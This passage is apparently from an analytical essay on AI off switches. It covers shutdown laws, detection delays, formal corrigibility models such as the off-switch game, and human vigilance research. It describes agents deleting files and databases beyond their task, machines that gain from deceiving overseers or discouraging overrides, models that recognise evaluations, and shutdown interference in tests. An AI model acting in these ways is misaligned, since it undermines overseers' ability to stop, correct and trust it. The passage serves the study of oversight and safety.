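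The bill would improve on the June procedure by requiring DHS to find that an incident had occurred, keep its response proportionate and explain the order to Congress. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but its first appeal would go to the Secretary who had issued it. The order would stay in force during that appeal, which would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

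Requiring that an incident has already occurred offers some protection against orders based on mere suspicion. It also means DHS could not order a stop in response to a credible warning alone, and for one kind of incident it might have to wait for ten deaths.

### Which rules require someone to notice

Of these measures, only Article 14 requires a provider to give people the means to notice a failure as well as to stop the system, though it does not require proof that they would notice one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the means to stop and a report from any company that becomes aware of an incident. The June order required only the stop.

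The government's terms for lifting that order did include detection. In a letter reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These commitments come from one company and mainly concern people who misuse its models. They would not help a receptionist notice that an agent, working as instructed, had deleted the wrong twin.

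## The argument that a stop button comes too late

Even a person watching for failures may recognise one only after the harm is done. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early version of this warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He was answering a common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but possibly not until long after it had finished. When a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete", he wrote, its users had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

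Wiener worried more about missing information than about a broken switch. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. One of his examples is a driver who hits a wall before he can react. A machine that takes months to ruin its owner can also be too fast for him if he learns of the failure too late. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity fills its warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

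Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. That may be a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wills of their own, but it doesn't address the problem of timing, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified.

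### Arnold and Scheutz's argument

By the 2010s, researchers were designing AI systems that would not resist being switched off. Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, granted for the sake of argument that these designs work, and objected that they leave out the harder part of the problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Proposals for a "big red button" aim to keep an AI system from learning to avoid or block an interruption.
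2. A button that the system can't block still does nothing until someone presses it, and nobody has a reason to press it before detecting a violation.
3. The proposals don't explain how anyone would detect the violation, or how much risk would justify a stop.
4. If people detect the violation only once the system is misbehaving, some harm has already got through. To detect it earlier, they need a way to examine how the system learns and decides, which the button does not give them.
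5. The button can therefore be only a back-up, and most of the work of keeping the system safe has to happen before anyone reaches for it.

The argument is about proposals such as safe interruptibility, which adjusts how a system learns from interruptions, and the off-switch game, which relies on the system being uncertain about its goals. Neither covers how a person would notice a violation. This is a limit on what the designs can achieve and not a mistake in them, because their designers were trying to keep systems from resisting being stopped.

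Arnold and Scheutz give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An off switch would have worked on the cars, but regulators looking at the test results had no reason to use one. Switching the cars off would not have corrected the software either. Arnold and Scheutz ask what would prevent an interrupted system from returning to the same point after a restart.

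The title is stronger than the argument supports. Some harm occurs before any stop, but whether the stop comes "too late" depends on how much harm occurs.

### The arithmetic of delay

If a failing system does harm at a steady rate, the harm that gets through before it halts is approximately

H ≈ r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

where r is the harm done per unit of time and the three delays are the times people take to detect the failure, decide to stop the system and bring it to a halt. The estimate holds until there is nothing left to damage. If the failure spreads as it goes on, r rises and the last minutes of delay cost more than the first.

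Software can do harm very quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. The table compares two cases. In the first, which is invented, an agent deletes 480 files a second and the user notices within a minute. The second is the clinic's agent, on the assumption that it wrongly deletes two twins' records a day and that a month passes before anyone realises.

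| | Fast failure (files) | Slow failure (patient records) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | 480 a second | 2 a day |
| Time to detect | 60 seconds | 30 days |
| Time to decide | 10 seconds | 1 day |
| Time to stop | 5 seconds | 1 hour |
| Lost before the halt | 36,000 | About 62 |
| Lost if the button works instantly | 33,600 | About 62 |
| Lost if detection takes half as long | 21,600 | About 32 |

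An instant button would save about 7% of the files the user would otherwise lose. In the clinic, it would save an average of one record in every dozen such failures. The proportion saved is the stopping time divided by the total delay, so a faster button helps little when people take far longer to notice the failure.

A faster stop button helps much more when stopping is the slow part. Yue, for instance, had already noticed that her agent was deleting emails, but lost time getting to her computer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay at an AI company into the time before an automated monitor flags the agent's behaviour, the time before a person begins to review the flag, and the time from review to remedy. It quotes OpenAI's account of an incident in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three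 minutes later, and staff stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The last interval made up almost 90% of the delay. Staff may have spent some of that time working out what the agent was doing, so a faster control would not necessarily have saved all of it.

The delays also depend on how many flags are waiting for review. Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of agents' activity a week. Pistillo and colleagues point out that at this rate, an incident that set off 5,000 flags would leave a backlog lasting years (5,000 flags at 50 a week would take 100 weeks). Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a monitor that flags every bad action within seconds still doesn't shorten the wait for a person to look at the last flag.

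### When any delay is too long

Some harm happens all at once instead of building up while the system runs. The whole loss S then occurs however short the delay is, so cutting the delay from an hour to a second doesn't reduce the loss.

In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains what happened from the side of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had been trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion would help. It found a digital key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it to send Railway a single request, which Railway's servers carried out immediately. Someone watching the agent's screen would have had at most a few seconds to see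 what it intended, and could not have stopped the deletion once the request was sent.

In such cases a person can help only before the action, or afterwards if they can undo it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions and for undo functions where they are technically feasible. A prompt gives the person time, but they still have to recognise the problem, so a user who thinks the deletion is routine maintenance will approve it.

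PocketOS was lucky that Railway managed to recover the data. At the time, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but they could not undo one that a program requested directly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48 hours would now apply to both, so a customer in PocketOS's position would have two days to notice a deletion that took nine seconds.

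The same window would hardly help the clinic. The staff stop the agent after 31 days, so they could restore only the last two days of deletions, or about four records out of 62. A short undo period protects very well against a sudden loss that everyone notices, but a slow loss can go unnoticed until most of it is too old to undo.

### What a late stop can still save

Agents rarely do anything as drastic as deleting a company's database. According to the software company Cosmic's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This is a good reason to doubt that stop buttons are generally too late. Still, at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Many of those would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary email, but the percentage doesn't measure how much damage the others could do. Even a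 reversible mistake can't be corrected until someone notices it.

Slow failures leave more time for a stop, but they tend to be harder to notice. Wiener's factory owner had six months to stop making bottles, and in the clinic, no single day looks alarming. Perez finds a similar weakness in legal institutions. They can stop a system once its harm is visible, but they do badly with catastrophes that unfold before a court or agency can assemble evidence, and with small harms that need stopping before they add up. A low rate of harm is therefore reassuring only if the harm doesn't take correspondingly longer to detect.

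A late stop can still be well worth making. Suppose the folder in the fast example held 100,000 files. The user who halted the agent after 75 seconds would have saved 64,000 of them. If users noticed only one such failure in ten, and always at that speed, the button would still save an average of 6,400 files per failure, which is a lot for something that costs almost nothing to provide. This is consistent with the position of Arnold and Scheutz, who call the button "just one form of back-up" and include a shutdown mechanism in their own proposal, but object to treating the back-up as the main safeguard.

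### Testing the system while it works

Ideally, Arnold and Scheutz would have designers write ethical principles into an AI system explicitly, so that engineers could verify in advance how it would behave. They expected most systems to be too opaque for this. For those, they propose an "ethical core" that tests the system repeatedly throughout its working life:

1. The AI system runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The ethical core runs underneath, where the system can't observe or alter it.
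2. From time to time, perhaps at random, the core matches a simulated environment to what the system's sensors are picking up, then makes a copy of the system.
3. The original carries on working. The core puts the copy into the simulation and presents it with an ethically difficult situation, for which the core already holds the correct response.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core discards it. If it doesn't, the core shuts down both, after bringing the original to an orderly state.

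One of their examples is a rescue robot whose task is to report the locations of wounded people after a disaster. The robot might learn that it can report more of them by injuring healthy people first. If a copy did this in a simulated earthquake, people would detect the problem before the real robot had hurt anyone, and the delays that followed would cause no harm.

This works only if the simulated case is close enough to the real one that the copy's response predicts the original's. Arnold and Scheutz expect this to be harder than hiding the test. They have no method yet for judging effects that take a long time to appear. For example, a way of sharing out supplies might look fair on a small scale but eventually cause severe shortages. They also cannot say how much blame a system should bear for helping another system do harm, or for merely letting harm happen nearby.

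Someone also has to write down the correct responses, and the proposal leaves open whose ethical views the simulations should incorporate and what organisation should oversee them. The core shuts down any system whose responses differ from those written down, so if a written response is wrong, the core will halt a system that was behaving acceptably or pass one that wasn't.

The larger problem is that testing can also miss faults. The core can find a fault only if some scenario brings it out. For the clinic's agent, it would need a scenario with twins and an answer key that identifies them as different people. As with a custom rule for flagging deletions, someone would have to think of twins first. A generator that varied the records at random might produce the case, but the test would still have to specify that the two records should stay separate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the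 same difficulty for kill switches that respond to preset events, since someone has to anticipate the events.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Arnold and Scheutz's. It argues that testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take, so people have to supervise agents as they run. Arnold and Scheutz's tests continue after deployment, which gives them more chances to find a fault but does not reduce the number of possible failures.

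More chances also take time. Suppose the core runs a test at regular intervals of length T, and each test independently has a probability h of exposing a particular fault. If the fault can arise at any point between tests, the average time before the core finds it is

T × (1/h − ½)

With one test a day and a one-in-four chance that each test finds the fault, the average delay before it is found is three and a half days. The delay is harmless if nothing causes the fault to do damage in that time. If no scenario triggers the fault, the chance of success, h, is zero and the core never finds it.

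A system that can tell when it is being tested may lower h for the faults that matter most. For this reason, Arnold and Scheutz insist that the copy must not notice the simulation. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour, much as Volkswagen's cars did. They add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning to pursue goals their developers did not intend. Arnold and Scheutz concede that a system can pass their test and still behave badly. Someone would have to keep watching a system that had passed, and would need a way to stop it.

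## Formal models of a machine that lets itself be switched off

Arnold and Scheutz objected that designs for interruptible machines leave out how anyone would notice a violation. Two of the best-known mathematical models of such machines treat the button press as an external input. In a third, the off-switch game, a human presses the button exactly when the machine's next action would do harm. The game can also model a human who often fails to recognise harm, which gives the machine less reason to leave the switch alone.

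### Making the machine indifferent to the button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair a broken shutdown button or report the fault, and any new system it built would also be corrigible. Soares and colleagues expected capable machines to lack these properties by default. A machine that acts to maximize its expected score usually has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it will score more if it keeps running, whatever the score measures.

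The model has three steps. The machine takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the machine observes their choice and takes a final action. The aim is to find a score that makes the machine shut down after a press but gives it no reason to prevent a press or to cause one.

A fixed reward for shutting down works only if the amount is right. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 and shutting down on command is worth 4. If the machine misleads its programmers and so cuts the chance that they press the shutdown button from 50% to 10%, its expected score rises from 7 to 9.4. The machine gains as long as the deception itself lowers its score by less than 2.4. If shutting down were worth 20, the machine would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

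Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutting down according to the machine's first action, a:

f(a) = E[task score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

E is the expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Adding f(a) to the shutdown score makes the machine's expected total the same whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that the machine will then shut down when someone presses the button, and will not give up even a little of its expected score to change the chance of a press.

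The correction also has two faults. Because the machine loses nothing when the button is pressed, it will make no effort to ensure that a shutdown works properly. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a small inconvenience to make that machinery stop on command. The second fault is that the machine arranges its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The machine values every action as if nobody will press the button. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution that met all their requirements.

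For each action the machine might take, their model includes a probability that the programmers will press the button, but it doesn't describe how they decide. The proof holds whether or not they press at the right moments. Later statements of the problem also take the button press as given. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

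### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies machines that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. One example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses its reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes brought in. In a worse case, a robot could learn to disable its off button.

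A machine is safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. After any number of them, it should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the machine's behaviour instead of as an event in its surroundings. Whether this is enough depends on how the machine learns:

- **Q-learning** judges an action by assuming that the machine will make the best available choice next. A forced action doesn't change that assumption, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.
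- **Sarsa** judges an action by what the machine actually did next, including anything an interruption forced it to do. It therefore learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. A small change fixes this, which is to update the estimate with the action the machine would have chosen for itself.

The proofs require that pressing the button sometimes has no effect early in learning, which would be awkward in an emergency stop. The chance that it works rises towards 100% only over time. This condition is needed because a learning machine has to try everything often enough, and constant interruptions could prevent that.

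Orseau and Armstrong point out that their probabilities describe whether the machine is interrupted once a human has pressed the button, not whether she presses it. Their definition has to hold for any rule about when interruptions happen, sensible or not. This is useful because a nervous operator who halts the robot for no reason won't teach it to avoid her. But it also means the guarantee doesn't cover whether she halts it when she should. A safely interruptible agent could delete every twin's record in the clinic's database, even though it would stop without resistance if the receptionist pressed the button.

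### The off-switch game

In both of these models, a press carries no information about whether the machine was doing something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares such a press to a lightning strike. In that paper's game, the machine tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is, and it treats her decision to stop it as evidence.

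The machine is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each value that U might take. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her decide. The payoffs are:

| Machine's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
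| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the human is perfectly rational and stops the machine exactly when U is negative. If the machine defers, the result is U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The three choices are then worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

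E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The gain of 6 over acting is the expected loss that the human prevents, 0.2 × 30, and a machine that disabled its off switch would lose that gain.

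Deferring is still better when the machine is confident, but the gain is smaller. If the chance of the bad outcome is only 1%, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the machine is certain that the action is good, the gain is zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake.

The human in this game has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. She also has no detection delay, because the machine waits for her answer before doing anything. The game is closer to an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it, than to a red button on a machine that is already running.

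### A human who doesn't notice

The next calculation is an illustration that builds on the game but is not from the original paper. The action is still worth +10 or −30, but the human now makes mistakes. She stops a bad action with probability d (her hit rate) and a good one with probability f (her false alarm rate). Asking her reduces the payoff by c, for instance through lost time.

A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − f, and a bad one slips past her with probability 1 − d. Deferring is worth

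0.8 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − d) − c = 8(1 − f) − 6(1 − d) − c

Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is better only if

6d > 8f + c

The left side is the harm that her hits prevent, and the right side is what her false alarms and the asking cost. If asking is free, the results for different humans are:

| Human | d | f | Value of deferring | Gain over acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 8 | +6 |
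| Catches 15 failures in 20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6.1 | +4.1 |
| Catches 1 failure in 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

When d, f and c are all zero, deferring is worth 8 − 6 = 2, the same as acting, so the machine has no reason to either bypass the human or consult her. If it asks, she approves, and the bad action goes ahead one time in five, as it would without her. If asking reduces the payoff at all, the machine does better by not asking.

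False alarms and losses from asking the human can make deferring worse than acting. Misses also make deferring less useful, but they can't make it worse than acting if there are no false alarms or losses from asking. A machine may therefore defer reliably to a human who hardly ever catches a failure, and anyone who checked only whether it defers would think the arrangement was safe.

Rare failures make the condition harder to meet. The operator in the second row of the table, from the earlier example, watched an agent take 1,000 actions, of which 20 were failures. Suppose each good action is worth 10 and each failure costs 30, as before. Her 15 hits save 450, but her 49 false alarms lose 490. Asking her about every action would leave her employer slightly worse off, even if her time were free. With the same skill, she was well worth asking when one action in five was bad. If each failure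 cost 40 instead, her hits would save 600 and she would be worth asking again.

The machine can use only its own estimates of d and f. If it overrates the human, it will keep asking her even if she approves everything, and if it underrates her, it will bypass her even when she would have caught the mistake. Finding the actual rates for real people requires experiments.

Delay also reduces the gain. Suppose the machine starts work at once and the human can only interrupt it. If half the harm occurs before she recognises it, each hit saves 15 instead of 30, and the left side of the condition falls from 6d to 3d. If the work is useful only once it is finished, a false alarm still loses the full 10, so she must catch twice as many failures to justify the same number of false alarms.

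### Humans who choose badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered imperfect humans. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear and the child is unlikely to understand a fault in its driving, so the car should not let her decide whether to switch it off.

Their mathematical version is a human who chooses noisily. She allows an action of value U with probability

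1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how noisy she is. With β close to zero she is nearly perfect, and with a very large β she might as well toss a coin. If β is 10 in the running example, she stops the bad action about 95% of the time and wrongly stops the good one about 27% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.6, still well above 2.

This human makes her mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the bad action were worth −300 instead of −30, she would almost never let it through. That may describe someone who sees the options clearly and sometimes chooses carelessly, but it doesn't describe someone who can't see the problem. If the clinic's receptionist sees only a running count of deletions, she is no more likely to stop a very harmful deletion than a less harmful one.

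One of their theorems covers this case too. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises a little. P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty, but only if her decisions respond to the action's value. If they don't, the slope is zero and the gain can't be positive. For a human who approves everything, the second term is also zero when the machine's best guess is to act, so Δ is zero, as in the running example.

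Under the formula, a very uncertain machine nearly always defers. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, because it can no longer identify which actions are worth proposing. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from. They recommend that designers represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

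Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal curves and noisy choice. They proved that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever the shape of its beliefs. In the running example they are:

- the probability that the action is good (0.8)
- its average value if it is good (10)
- its average value if it is bad (−30)
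- the probability that the human allows a good action (1 − f)
- the probability that she stops a bad one (d)

Putting these into their proof gives 8(1 − f) − 6(1 − d), the value of deferring before the cost of asking. (The theorem as printed has the wrong subscript on one term, so anyone checking the formula should use the proof.)

Their result applies to any pattern of mistakes, including a human who is good at approving and poor at stopping. They represent a mistaken human as one who, on that occasion, rationally pursues the opposite goal. In their model, the receptionist who lets the deletion through wanted the twin's record gone. This doesn't change the machine's calculation, but it would mislead a designer trying to reduce the mistakes into giving the receptionist different instructions instead of a better screen.

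*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises this model as artificial, partly because the machine never learns what the human prefers. The paper instead treats the human's choice as a signal about her preferences. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the game to several machines and finds that designers can, in particular cases, make them defer by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and how rational the human is.

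### A rational human who can't see everything

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a machine and a human that share the same goal but each see only part of the situation. The machine can do better by not asking the human, even though she reasons perfectly from what she sees.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains a piece of code that works on only one of the versions. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

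| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 (works) | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 (works, and faster) |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she agrees. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

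Now suppose the assistant asks the human before running modern code but runs legacy code without asking. Legacy code yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The human refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and agrees to it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, so even a machine that shares the human's goal should sometimes act without asking her. Legacy code does little damage when it fails, and if the assistant asked, she would refuse it on the version where it works.

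The example also shows the limits of counting hits and false alarms. When the assistant always asks, the human stops one of the two bad combinations and one of the two good ones, so her hit rate and false alarm rate are both 50%, which is no better than chance by that measure. Yet always asking is worth 1, while always running the code is worth only 0.5, because she stops the crash, misses only the harmless failure, and keeps the better of the two good outcomes. The running example couldn't show this because all its bad actions were equally bad.

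The assistant could also tell her what kind of code it has. She would then run the code only where it works, for an expected payoff of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2, and always asking would be the best policy. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer to the human without loss if she has all its relevant information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of hers.

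Partial improvements in the human's information have less predictable effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only whether hers is a version 1 or a version 2, and the assistant does best by always asking. If she can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets to decide less often. The assistant's question also serves as a message, since she learns from it which type of code is involved, and she can use that better when she knows the full version number. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the machine send her more messages can also reduce how often it defers. Better information never lowers the payoff when both play as well as possible, but the number of questions could be a misleading measure of safety.

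Although the machine in these examples bypasses the human for her own benefit, Garber and colleagues give a reason to object. The payoff in a model may not capture everything she cares about, so maximising it can go against her wishes. They also assume that asking is free, that the game has only one round, and that the human is rational. The first assumption matters most here. They cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main conclusions of the original off-switch game require free feedback, which agrees with the role of c in the illustration.

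### Keeping the switch but discouraging its use

Garber and colleagues prove that a human can do worse with more information if she judges each of the machine's proposals only by what she herself sees, without considering why the machine has asked her. A machine trying to help her could therefore have a reason to show her less. The off switch would still work, but she would know less when deciding whether to use it.

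*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reaches a similar worry from a different starting point. It considers a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that a human override would correct a mistake. In the running example, this machine would give the bad outcome a probability of zero, so it would gain nothing by asking, and any false alarm would leave it worse off. Clark argues that such a machine gains from making an override less likely, whatever its goal is.

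Clark argues that a goal of protecting human welfare would not remove this incentive. Such a goal would rule out harming people, but the machine could make an override less likely without harming anyone, for instance by influencing the few people who have the power to stop it. They would formally keep that power but never use it. He accepts that the incentive alone isn't enough to predict how a machine will behave, and that researchers dispute how common such settled machines are. He agrees with the off-switch literature that deferring can be the better choice for a machine that is uncertain about its goal.

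### Why uncertainty does not guarantee deference

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that even an uncertain machine may not defer. In his main example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. So there is a 90% chance that she would benefit, by 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she would lose, by 5 on average. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right.

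Now suppose that her answer is misleading with a small probability ε. The assistant may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Asking is then worth

40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a similar example exists in which the machine is confident enough not to ask.

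Nearly all of this effect comes from false alarms. In the illustration's notation, asking is worthwhile only if 0.5d > 40.5f, because a wrong "no" loses a good booking worth 45 on average, while a correct "no" avoids a loss of only 5. If Alice sometimes approved bad bookings but never refused good ones, asking would still be slightly better than not asking. The example therefore shows how a confident machine comes to ignore an overseer who objects too often. An overseer who misses failures poses a different problem, since the machine may keep deferring to her but she won't stop it.

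Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to gathering free information, which can't leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth replies that someone who gathers information can still choose what to do afterwards, but a machine that defers has to accept the answer. With an error rate of 2%, his assistant could listen to Alice's answer without loss, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

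Neth grants that a machine can reasonably ignore an unreliable answer if its prior, its beliefs before it asks, is sensible. But the off-switch game was attractive because it is hard to write down the right goal, and a machine that deferred would not need a perfect one. If deferring depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows an example in which a machine stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

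Neth also doubts that every machine would value information. The usual proof that information is valuable assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case, or if it suspects that its updating could go wrong, which is possible because exact updating is too hard to compute in general. In reply to a supporter of the off-switch game who objects that such cases will be rare, Neth argues that misleading answers are common and that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

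He rejects only the claim that teaching machines what people want as they go along guarantees an off switch, not the idea of teaching them this way. His objections also do not show that today's systems calculate in this way, since nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, but that alone does not show that they were following the reasoning in any of these formal models.

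## Experiments on how well people notice failures

A machine benefits from deferring to a person only if that person catches enough of its mistakes. We can't learn from a formal model how many mistakes people actually catch. Psychologists have been measuring this since the Second World War, first in people who watched for rare signals and later in people who supervised automatic equipment. More recently, researchers have tested people who supervise AI agents.

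### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of this research, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

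Other experimenters have since found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in many tasks. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

People notice more signals when they are strong, stay visible for a few seconds or come often. They notice fewer when the harmless events in between come quickly or at irregular intervals. An agent's log has most of the features that make signals hard to notice. Harmless lines scroll past in quick, uneven bursts, and the rare bad line looks like the lines around it and soon leaves the screen.

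But the Clock Test was much simpler than reading a log, and experiments with more complex displays produced different results. In one, performance began to decline with the first signal. In others, people hardly got worse over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. The half-hour figure is therefore only a rough guide to how long someone can usefully watch an agent.

The review also considers whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or only more reluctant to report them. In many experiments, false alarms fell along with hits, which suggests reluctance. People may learn that signals are rare and want more evidence before reporting one. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly when signals are faint, events come fast or the task relies on memory. The clinic's receptionist would face all three difficulties if she had to pick out a twin's name from a scrolling list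 while remembering which patients have twins.

### Supervising automation that usually works

Unlike the people in Mackworth's test, who had to catch every signal, the supervisor of an automatic system has to catch only what the system misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the method in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, with results for 24 adults.

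Each person kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted off centre. The program usually detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The experimenters had told everyone that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

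For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults caught in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with changing reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults the program missed. Those with constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap widened as the experiment went on. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with constant reliability then improved, but they never caught up with the other group.

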